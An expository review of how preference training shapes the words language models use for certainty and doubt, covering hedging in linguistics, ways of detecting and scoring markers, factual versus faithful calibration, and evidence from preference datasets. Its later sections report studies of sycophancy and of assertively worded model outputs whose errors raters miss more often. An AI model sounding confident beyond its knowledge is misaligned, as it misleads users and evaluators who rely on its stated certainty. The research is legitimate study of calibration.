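# How preference training changes the words language models use for certainty and doubt

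## Markers of certainty and doubt, and how a model is trained to use them

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that show how firmly a speaker commits to a claim, or on what evidence, such as "probably", "I'm not sure", "definitely" and "according to the census". Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use these markers, and their training affects how often and where. Part of that training, called preference training, adjusts a model according to judgments of which of two answers is better. Researchers want to know whether preference training changes a model's words for certainty and doubt, and how well the resulting words match how likely its answers are to be correct.

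Take the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A model might answer "It's Nouakchott", "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure", or "It's definitely Nouakchott". All three are correct, but the second gives a reader a reason to look the answer up, while "definitely" in the third discourages it. The first is harder to interpret because it has no marker. People who state something flatly in conversation usually take responsibility for it, so listeners assume they know. But a model that never hedges produces the same flat sentence whether its answer is reliable or a guess.

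One widely used chatbot behaved much like this not long ago. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedge was in a wrong answer, nearly nine in ten wrong answers had no hedge. Newer models have since replaced that one, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not describe current chatbots.

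The markers are also imprecise. Across the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

### What linguists mean by a hedge

The term "hedge" entered linguistics with a different meaning from the one it has in research on language models. The linguist George Lakoff was interested in categories with blurred edges, such as "bird". People rank a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a penguin as a far better one than a bat. In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) used the word for expressions "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy" along such a scale. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or nearly so, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin simply is a bird. His list also includes words that sharpen a claim, such as "very", "really" and "strictly speaking".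 None of his bird sentences expresses uncertainty on the speaker's part.

Later linguists applied the word "hedge" to the speaker's commitment. For Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, a hedge shows either that a writer isn't fully committed to a claim or that the writer doesn't want to express that commitment categorically. A writer can therefore hedge without being in doubt. Hyland gives three reasons why academics hedge. Writing "X may cause Y" can accurately describe what the evidence supports, it protects the writer if the claim later proves wrong, and it leaves readers room to judge for themselves, which they tend to take as respect.

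The opposite of a hedge is a booster, or certainty marker, such as "definitely", "certainly" or "I am sure that". In a thesis on modality in academic writing, Zugno (2018) quotes Hyland's earlier account that boosters "allow writers to express conviction and assert a proposition with confidence". Papers on language models often call certainty markers "strengtheners" and hedges "weakeners".

Markers of certainty and doubt both belong to what linguists call epistemic modality. *Hedging*, a survey chapter put online by the German university Viadrina, cites John Lyons's 1977 definition, under which an utterance is epistemically modal if the speaker "explicitly qualifies his commitment to the truth of the proposition". Adverbs such as "perhaps" and verbs such as "may" do this, though "may" can also grant permission.

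Evidential markers are a related group that give the basis for a claim, such as hearsay, inference or something the speaker saw. In "Wikipedia says it's Nouakchott", the words "Wikipedia says" are an evidential. Whether they strengthen or weaken the answer depends on how much the reader trusts Wikipedia. They also shift some of the responsibility for the claim to Wikipedia. Evidentials are therefore hard to place on a single scale from doubt to certainty, and a study that counts every "according to" as a hedge will get a different result from one that counts it as support.

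#### Doubt, vagueness and politeness

Some hedging words express no doubt about the claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) made the classic attempt to separate these from words that do in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, which analyzed how doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to each other. They distinguished approximators, which change the content of a claim, from shields, which change the speaker's relation to it. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, and the doctor may be quite certain that the feet were that bluish color. In "I think his feet were blue", "I think" is a shield because the doctor makes a definite claim about the color without fully committing to it.

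Gribanova and Gaidukova, in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, apply the finer version of this scheme, which splits shields into plausibility shields, such as "I think" and "probably", and attribution shields, such as "according to her mother" and "Wikipedia says". Shields are what matter for the study of language models, because a model that writes "Nouakchott has roughly a million inhabitants" is rounding a figure and may be just as certain as one that gives the exact count.

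The distinction is clearer in theory than in practice. The Viadrina chapter quotes the linguist John Skelton's complaint that it seems "sustainable only in the abstract", and adds that whether an expression is a hedge always depends on context. A word list can therefore misidentify hedges.

The other complication is that speakers also hedge to be polite. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph," an example from Ulmer and colleagues, may have no doubt that the listener misunderstood. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose theory of politeness most later work builds on, explain such hedges as a way of saving face, either the listener's or the speaker's own. Speakers use them more toward people of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. According to *Gender Aspect of Hedging*, Janet Holmes distinguished the epistemic function of hedges, which is to express uncertainty,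 from their affective function, which is to build solidarity with the listener. The women she studied often hedged to be friendly, which counted against the older view that women hedge more because they are less sure of themselves.

A chatbot learns from text in which some hedges express doubt and others are polite. When it responds to a draft with "you might want to look at the second paragraph again", the "might" is probably courtesy. Training that makes a model politer can therefore increase the number of hedges it uses without changing how much doubt it expresses about facts.

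### Three stages of training

Developers usually train an assistant in three stages, each of which can affect its epistemic markers in a different way.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. It hedges roughly where similar text would, and the amount of hedging varies widely by genre. Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per thousand words in 56 research articles, ranging from 20.0 in marketing to 8.2 in electrical engineering. In another comparison, across three disciplines, he found almost three times as many hedges in research articles as in textbooks, which mostly set out what a field already accepts. Much of the factual text on the internet presumably resembles textbooks, which would fit the observation by Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition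 is a Way Forward*, that base models rarely express doubt unprompted.

The "perhaps" in a biology paper reflects what the biologist knew, so a model that learns to put "perhaps" where biologists put it may not learn to use it where its own knowledge runs out. *It's All Training (2026)* shows that training text can be designed to narrow this gap. It uses small models and a synthetic corpus, SYNTH, whose reasoning passages flag individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with at least 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers), answers were less accurate when uncertain flags dominated the reasoning. A model with 56 million parameters also used the flags, but its factual accuracy score was 0.17 whichever kind dominated.

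The next stage is instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers train the base model on example requests paired with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing the text. The examples set a tone, including how an answer should sound when the answerer is unsure. But they are fixed in advance, while the right amount of doubt depends on what the model has learned by that point in its training. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. An example teaches false doubt if it answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, and false confidence if it confidently states a fact the model hasn't learned.

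Preference training follows. A rater, usually a person but sometimes another language model acting as a judge, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In the standard version, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking:

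P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards does not change these chances. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

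If raters repeatedly compare "It's Nouakchott" with "I think it's Nouakchott" and pick the plain version 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward for the plain version is about 0.4 higher. This gap can arise even if no rater strongly dislikes hedges or even notices them. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. How far the wording shifts depends on the size of the reward gap and how heavily the developers penalize drift from the starting model.

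Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as a constant times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the model being trained and under the starting model, then uses those rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Preference data record which answer a rater chose, but not why. A rater may have preferred "It's Nouakchott" to "I think it's Nouakchott" because it was shorter. The rater also cannot see how confident the model was, which matters more for calibration. "I think it's Nouakchott" looks the same whether the model would give that answer every time or would say Nouadhibou on the next attempt. Preference training can therefore make a model hedge more or less overall far more easily than it can teach the model to hedge on the right answers. It could still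 teach some of this, because a rater who checks the facts may punish a confident error more than a hedged one, and a reward model may learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

Training may also change a model's internal confidence, not just the words it uses. Yona and colleagues point to growing evidence that base models contain well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that later training stages degrade them. If so, a finished assistant that says "definitely" too often could be hedging less, have become more confident internally, or both. Comparing versions of one model from different stages helps distinguish these possibilities. In *MetaFaith*, for example, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested the open model Tulu 3 after instruction tuning, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

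### Factual and faithful calibration

Judging whether a model expresses the right amount of confidence requires a standard, and most calibration research has used the facts, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models (2026)*. A model is factually calibrated if its expressed confidence matches how often its claims are true, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right.

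Faithful calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and the model's own, intrinsic confidence. The usual definition comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the model the same question again, 20 times in their experiments, and taking the share of new answers that do not contradict the original one. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging by the response alone. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score for a response is

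faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, over all claims in the response

A single response can state some claims decisively and hedge others, so the wording of each claim needs to be compared separately with the model's confidence in it. In one example, a response about Barack Obama says outright that he is an American politician but hedges his year of birth, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Hedging a claim the model is sure of counts against the response as much as failing to hedge one it is unsure of.

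A model can be factually calibrated without being faithfully calibrated at all. If a model answers 100 questions, adds "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer, and gets 60 right, its factual calibration is perfect. But suppose that when the questions are repeated, the model gives the same answer every time on 50 of them, so its intrinsic confidence is 1.0, and 45 of those answers are right. On the other 50, only one new answer in five agrees with the original, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.2, and 15 are right. The stated confidence is then 0.4 too low on the first 50 questions and 0.4 too high on the rest, and a reader cannot tell which answers to check. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues likewise point out that uniform hedging can match the overall error rate and still be useless for any particular answer.

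The same invented model also shows the limits of faithfulness. If it used "definitely" in its first 50 answers, it would be perfectly faithful there and still wrong five times. Agreement among repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, and a model can repeat a mistake 20 times out of 20. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a more attainable goal than truth, even if readers care about truth rather than a model's consistency. A model may have no way to detect which of its stable answers are false, but it already contains information about which answers are unstable. They expect that only more knowledge will correct the remaining confident errors.

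Improving a model's factual calibration can make its wording less faithful. Liu and colleagues applied two methods meant to improve factual calibration to four models instructed to express uncertainty where appropriate. Faithfulness, averaged so that every level of confidence counted equally, fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. A third method, temperature scaling, left it about the same or raised it in most cases. So a developer who reports better calibration may have improved the model's numerical confidence estimates while making its wording less faithful.

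Preference training raises three questions about words for certainty and doubt. Do raters mark down hedged answers, and does the model then stop hedging? Does readers' trust depend on these words, so that leaving out "I think" changes what people do with an answer? And how can developers train a model so that its words match its confidence?

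## Finding the markers in a text and putting numbers on them

To find out whether preference training makes a model hedge less, a researcher has to count its hedges before and after. This is difficult because many English words that express doubt also have other uses, and people often express doubt in phrases that no short word list contains. Comparing a model's words with its confidence also requires deciding what probability a word like "probably" conveys.

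### A passage marked up by hand

Take this invented answer to a question about Mauritania:

> Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania. It probably has about 1.4 million inhabitants, but you may want to check that figure. The national statistics office publishes a yearbook, and you may cite it freely. I'm not certain that the latest edition is online.

A careful annotator would find doubt in two places. "Probably" weakens the claim about the number of inhabitants, and "not certain" weakens the claim that the latest edition is online. "About" only rounds the figure. "May" gives permission in "you may cite it" and makes advice more polite in "you may want to check".

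That advice is the hardest phrase to classify. People rarely suggest checking a fact they are sure of, so a reader might trust the figure less, even though the word "may" doesn't express doubt about it. The classification matters little in this passage, because "probably" already marks the same claim. But if an answer's only marker were "you may want to check this", the classification would decide whether the answer counts as hedged. It is reasonable to record advice to check as its own category.

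| Claim | Marker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nouakchott is the capital | none | plain |
| It has about 1.4 million inhabitants | "probably" | hedged |
| The statistics office publishes a yearbook | none | plain |
| Readers are free to cite the yearbook | none ("may" gives permission) | plain |
| The latest edition is online | "not certain" | hedged |

### Three ways to detect markers

The simplest method is a word list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used one to study how four models explained their verdicts on moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The list has twelve hedges, including "seems", "may", "probably" and "unclear", and seven certainty markers, including "clearly" and "definitely". A program matches whole words, so that "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". It cancels a match if "not", "no", "never" or another negative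 occurs among the three words before it. The result is a single score:

net stance = (certainty markers − hedges) / words × 100

In the 43-word Nouakchott passage, the program would count three hedges, "probably" and both uses of "may", for a score of −7.0. It would miss "not certain", because the list has "certainly" and "uncertain" but not "certain". Only one of the three matches expresses doubt about a claim, and the total is close to the correct total of two only because the errors partly cancel. A model that only became more polite would therefore score as less sure of its facts.

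The rule about negatives keeps "not clearly" from counting as certainty, but it only deletes the match, so the doubt the phrase expresses isn't counted. The rule can also delete real hedges. In "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", "not" comes two words before "maybe", so applying the rule literally deletes "maybe" and leaves the answer with no counted hedges. Stopping the search for negatives at a comma would fix this case.

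Van Nuenen and Sachdeva adapted their list to the material. They considered "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as possible hedges, but read 200 uses and found none that expressed doubt, since "Your reaction is reasonable" is a verdict in these explanations. They left those words out. They checked only the words they excluded, so there is no error rate for "may" and the other words they kept.

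Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built their list from what models had written. They gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, usually asking them to express certainty or doubt, and read the answers to find markers. They then wrote search patterns for these markers, checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and revised the patterns. After six rounds, accuracy was above 90%, and they had 76 certainty markers and 105 hedges.

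Patterns for whole phrases can find doubt that a list of single words misses, as in "not completely certain" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". But checking a sample of matches mostly shows how many are correct, since markers that fit no pattern never enter the sample. The patterns also reflect the prompts used. The sixth most common certainty marker was "certainty level: high", presumably because many prompts asked for a certainty level. A chatbot would seldom write this without being asked. Zhou and colleagues warn that other researchers may need to adapt the scheme to new material.

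A language model can also extract the markers. Liu and Cohan (2026) extracted them this way in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* to test whether a model attaches a stable level of confidence to each marker. They split answers into sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, list the markers in each. They used another prompt to merge variants such as "possible" and "possibly". On 300 samples they annotated by hand, precision (the share of extracted markers that were right) was 0.97, and recall (the share of real markers that the model found) was 1.0.

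Those figures measure agreement with Liu and Cohan's own definition of a marker, which suits their study better than it would suit a count of hedges:

- Their prompt excludes most phrases that name a source, such as "historical documentation confirms". One of its worked examples nevertheless extracts "based on the available information", so the boundary isn't clean.
- The prompt labels every marker a hedge, including "it's clear that" and "I know for a fact". Anyone counting doubt would have to separate the two directions afterward.
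- In one answer by GPT-5, "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae", the extracted marker is "often". The word says how frequently something happens and expresses no doubt about it.
- Liu and Cohan discard sentences with more than one marker. They had told the models to use at most one, so they lost little, but on ordinary text this would remove sentences like "I'm not sure, but it might be Nouakchott", which are among the most heavily hedged.

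Precision also depends on how common markers are. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge, so suppose half of the sampled sentences contained a marker. A precision of 0.97 with perfect recall would then mean the extractor wrongly found a marker in about 3% of the sentences that had none. When Zhou and colleagues didn't ask for markers, only 5% of answers had any. If 5% of sentences have a marker, then at the same error rate 1,000 sentences would contain 50 real markers and produce about 29 false ones, and precision would fall to 0.63.

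A language model prompted to separate doubt, certainty, sources and advice is probably the best of these tools for comparing training stages. A word list is still a useful check because it takes little compute and anyone can reproduce the count. Any method's error rates need checking by hand at every training stage. A base model and a finished assistant write differently, and if a detector makes more mistakes on one of them, hedging can appear to change when it hasn't.

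### From words to probabilities

In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by this, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed fixed meanings, such as about 93% for "almost certain", give or take 6 points, and about 75% for "probable", give or take 12. A fixed scale can work among analysts who have all learned it, but chatbot users have not agreed on one, so researchers have to measure how they understand the words.

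The psychologists Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu did much of the early measurement of probability phrases in the 1980s. They described each phrase by a curve showing how well one person thought it fit each probability. For one reader, "likely" might fit best at 70% and still be acceptable at 60% or 85%. Each person used the phrases fairly consistently, but people differed considerably from one another.

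The probability people attach to a phrase also depends on the event it describes. In one experiment by Wallsten's group, which Ulmer and colleagues review, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. In other experiments, people gave "possible" a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. A table that gives each phrase one number leaves out these effects.

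The computer scientist Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider has since surveyed how people understand such phrases. Liu and Cohan reproduce his results for 16 of them, and compare them with the average decisiveness that an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave to sentences containing each phrase:

| Phrase | Median reading | Middle half of readings | AI judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.93 |
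| We believe | 0.75 | 0.65–0.85 | 0.75 |
| Probably | 0.70 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.68 |
| Likely | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.71 |
| About even | 0.50 | 0.50–0.50 | 0.55 |
| Probably not | 0.25 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.33 |
| Unlikely | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 | 0.20 |
| Almost no chance | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.03 |

For 13 of the 16 phrases, the judge's average lies within the middle half of human readings. But the judge's prompt includes rated examples, such as a sentence with "probably" at 0.689 and one with "about even" at 0.506, which makes this agreement less impressive. Liu and Cohan also tested the judge on 800 texts that people had rated for assertiveness. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the average human rating, the highest of the eight models they tried. So an AI judge's score is much more dependable for a familiar phrase in a short sentence than for a longer text.

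The low numbers in the table also need care, because they can mean that the speaker is nearly certain a claim is false. "There's almost no chance that Nouadhibou is the capital," for example, gives Nouadhibou about a 2% probability of being the capital. Doubt is greatest near 50%, so a researcher has to decide which claim a number refers to before treating a low one as a sign of uncertainty.

Catarina Belém and colleagues compared how people and models interpret probability words in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarizes the earlier evidence that models give these words broadly human values, but that their own beliefs about the statement distort the values. If a speaker calls it "unlikely" that Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania, a model that knows it is the capital may report a higher probability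 than the speaker meant. An AI judge with this bias would rate a hedged true statement as more confident than an equally hedged false one, which would make a model's wording look better calibrated than it is. Replacing the names in a sentence with invented ones before the judge sees it should reduce the problem.

### Why an average is not enough

Researchers often reduce people's readings of a phrase to one number. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several older studies in a table that gives "very likely" 0.853, "possible" 0.464 and "not likely" 0.213. Where a study reported a range, the table uses its midpoint. In one study, the middle half of readings of "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. The table lists only 0.70, which leaves out how much readers disagreed.

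*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), by Bryan Eikema and colleagues, takes its values from a meta-analysis that gives averages for 35 expressions with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals show how precisely the studies estimated each average. They narrow as more people take part, even if those people disagree widely, so they can't replace a measure of spread.

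Averaging loses the most information for "possible". According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, it has the widest spread of any common probability expression, with people split between readings near zero and near 50%. If two of ten readers take "possible" to mean 5% and the other eight take it to mean 50%, the average is 41%, which none of them has in mind. If readers ignore answers that they think have less than a 20% chance of being right, two of the ten will ignore an answer described as "possible", although someone using the average would predict that nobody will.

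Using the average reading can also make a model's faithfulness score too high. If the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.41, it matches the average reading exactly, and the score is a perfect 1. But the model's confidence is 0.36 away from two of the readers' interpretations and 0.09 away from the other eight. Scoring each reader separately and then averaging gives 0.86. With the whole distribution, a developer could see that "possible" is a poor choice for this level of confidence and look for a phrase readers agree on.

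### Hard cases

Some markers combine certainty and doubt. In "fairly certain", the first word weakens the second. Zhou and colleagues put such phrases in a separate class, "weakened strengtheners", and readers' responses support that choice. They showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. For "I'm fairly certain it's", 64% would rely on it, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 36% for "I'm somewhat confident it's". The figures were 96% for "I am certain it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Each person makes up four percentage points, so the order of the mixed phrases is uncertain, but readers clearly disagreed about them. A pattern that looks for "certain" and ignores the word before it would count "fairly certain" as a marker of certainty, although about a third of these readers would not rely on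 an answer that began that way.

A text can also sound hesitant without saying what is in doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this performed hesitancy. Examples are "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" and "It depends on how one defines causation", when the writer then gives no definition. Bakhshi found 11.4 such markers per hundred sentences in argumentative essays by language models and 5.7 in those by human experts. Ordinary markers, such as "probably" and "the data suggest", were somewhat less common in the models' essays, at 24.2 against 28.3.

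Bakhshi used a language model for the annotation and didn't check it systematically against human annotators, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The method also can't establish everything the label implies, because it considers only the wording. "It depends on how one defines causation" is sometimes the most useful thing to say, and an ordinary marker isn't necessarily sincere, since a model can write "probably" out of habit. It still makes sense to count vague hesitancy separately, because it gives a reader no particular claim to check. A model that used more of it after training would sound more modest without becoming more informative.

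Many markers apply to only part of an answer. In "Nouakchott, the capital of Mauritania, probably has 1.4 million inhabitants", "probably" applies to the population but not to the claim that Nouakchott is the capital. Other markers cover every claim before them, as when an answer ends with "but I could be wrong about all of this". A detector that works one sentence at a time would mark only that last sentence. Like the faithfulness score, a count of hedges has to treat each claim separately, and someone has to decide which claims each marker covers.

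Other languages need more than a translated list of markers. Zhou and colleagues studied only English, and they note that the use of hedges and certainty markers varies widely across languages and cultures. In Turkish, for example, the verb ending *-miş* can show that the speaker knows something from hearsay or inference. "Gelmiş" can mean "apparently he came", with no separate word for "apparently", so a list of Turkish adverbs would miss it. The probabilities don't carry over automatically either, so each language needs its own survey of readers.

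### What to report

The basic measure is the number of hedges per claim, with certainty markers counted separately. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's net score is zero both for an answer with no markers and for one with three hedges and three certainty markers, though readers would find the two quite different. Rates per answer or per hundred words also change when training makes answers longer or wordier, even if the model hedges the same claims as before.

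Unlike the rate, the share of plain statements depends on how the hedges are spread across claims. Suppose two models each make ten claims and use four hedges. One hedges four different claims, while the other puts all four hedges in a single claim. Both have a rate of 0.4 hedges per claim, but 60% of the first model's claims are plain, compared with 90% of the second's. The Nouakchott passage also has a rate of 0.4, and 60% of its claims are plain.

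Finally, a study should report how well its annotators agree, and raw agreement can mislead when most claims are plain. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's paper gives an example from another task, in which two reviewers checked whether 100 edited dilemmas had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed 98% of the time, which is also the rate expected by chance, so kappa was zero.

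The same can happen with hedges. If two annotators each mark five sentences out of 100 and never choose the same one, they agree on 90% of the sentences, and kappa is about −0.05. Kappa can also be low when annotators make few mistakes, because one answer is so common. So it is best to publish, alongside kappa, how many sentences both annotators marked, how many only one marked, and how many neither marked.

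## Checking whether raters mark down hedged answers

Public preference datasets record many thousands of choices, so researchers can look for signs that raters dislike hedges without recruiting their own raters. The simplest check is to count the hedges in chosen and rejected answers. The result is easy to misread, though, because hedged answers also differ from unhedged ones in other ways, including how often they are right.

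### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues counted markers in four datasets that the OpenAssistant project had used to train an open reward model. Two come from OpenAI, one with answers that draw on web searches and one with summaries. The third is Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" (HH-RLHF) collection of chatbot conversations. The fourth, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", may not contain human choices, judging by its name.

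| Share of texts with | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| a certainty marker | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both kinds of marker were slightly more common in the rejected texts, although the researchers had expected more certainty markers in the chosen ones. Both differences were statistically significant. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, these shares can be used to calculate how often raters chose a text with a marker: about 47% of the time for hedges (4.47 out of 9.49) and 48% for certainty markers. Both figures would be 50% if markers had no connection with raters' choices.

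Direct comparisons gave similar results. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with certainty markers. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with certainty markers. Raters preferred plain texts to hedged ones 54.5% of the time if the 9% is a gap in percentage points, or about 52% of the time if it is a ratio. These rates correspond to a reward gap of between 0.1 and 0.2 in the Bradley–Terry model.

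Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. The data clearly show no preference for certainty markers. Raters did slightly prefer plain texts to hedged ones, but they preferred plain texts to texts with certainty markers by the same margin, so they may have favored answers without markers of either kind.

The three comparisons don't fit neatly on one scale. If plain texts beat certainty markers by 9 points, and certainty markers beat hedges by 8, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that plain texts will beat hedges by about 17 points, but the observed margin is 9. Some of this mismatch may be noise. But each comparison also uses different pairs of answers to different requests, so the comparisons differ in more than their markers.

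Much of the data also has no bearing on the question, because fewer than one pair in ten contains a hedge. In the summaries, a hedge may only repeat doubt from the original text. Search patterns built from multiple-choice answers may be less accurate on summaries and conversations.

### Finding preferences without a word list

A word list can only test for markers someone has already thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to find differences between answers, then checked which differences predicted raters' choices.

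They first use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then subtract one answer's list from the other's to represent how the two differ. Next, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few components, called features. The network has 32 features for each dataset but uses only about four for each pair of answers, which encourages each feature to represent one recognizable difference, such as whether an answer uses emojis.

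The features are numbers with no descriptions attached, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the answers differ. A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

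P(A is chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's value (positive if A shows it more than B), and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. β measures how strongly the feature is associated with an answer being chosen when length is held constant. Without ℓ, a feature common in long answers could seem to be preferred only because raters liked long answers. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

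They applied the method to seven datasets, and these features are the most relevant to hedging:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena | cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| PRISM | expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
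| Reddit | gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | gives a definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | hedging and tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on the person and circumstances | +1 |

Several of these effects are much larger than the ones Zhou and colleagues found, but most of the features cover more than hedging. The HH-RLHF feature combines doubt with evasion, and a rater could dislike an evasive reply such as "Why do you want to know?" but have nothing against "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure". When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model, one feature was deflecting a question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge", which again suggests that these raters were often rejecting answers that gave them nothing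 useful. The PKU-SafeRLHF feature closest to ordinary hedging had a small positive effect, which was probably noise, since only seven of that dataset's 16 features predicted choices significantly and ten had larger effects.

People's preferences also depend on the setting. PRISM's raters were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and they disliked both answers that avoided the question and answers that took a firm side. In Community Alignment, where many requests are for advice or recommendations, "it depends on your budget" may be what a good answer needs. The Reddit data consist of upvotes on comments written by people, and those who give definitive answers may know more, so the 8-point advantage could partly reflect better information.

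These figures don't show how raters treat hedges on factual questions. Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. They kept ambiguous cases, but the filter was meant to remove questions like "What is the capital of Mauritania?"

The features also explain HH-RLHF poorly. A reward model trained on the same choices predicted them considerably better than chance, but the features achieved only 30% of that improvement, compared with an average of 67% across the datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that the features may not cause raters' choices, but add that a model can learn from a feature either way, so raters who only dislike evasion could still teach a model to avoid expressing doubt.

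### Assertive wording and missed errors

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate confident wording from other qualities. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and relevance. One feature was which answer was more "authoritative and assertive", meaning that it was confident, commanding or forceful and might not adequately express nuance. They then used a single regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

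Raters were more likely to choose answers that were authoritative or truthful. In some versions of the analysis, authoritativeness predicted their choices better than agreement with the user's beliefs, the paper's main subject. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an authoritative answer would beat an otherwise similar one at most about 56% of the time.

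Controlling for truthfulness as well as length is an improvement, but GPT-4 judged the truthfulness. If GPT-4 also mistook some confident errors for facts, the regression would not fully separate the effect of truthfulness from that of tone. Authoritativeness also involves more than the absence of hedges. For example, "See a doctor today" is commanding and contains no epistemic marker. Zhou, Movva and Sharma all used HH-RLHF, so their results are not three independent confirmations of the same preference.

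In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritative and persuasive. The models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

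| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| none about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

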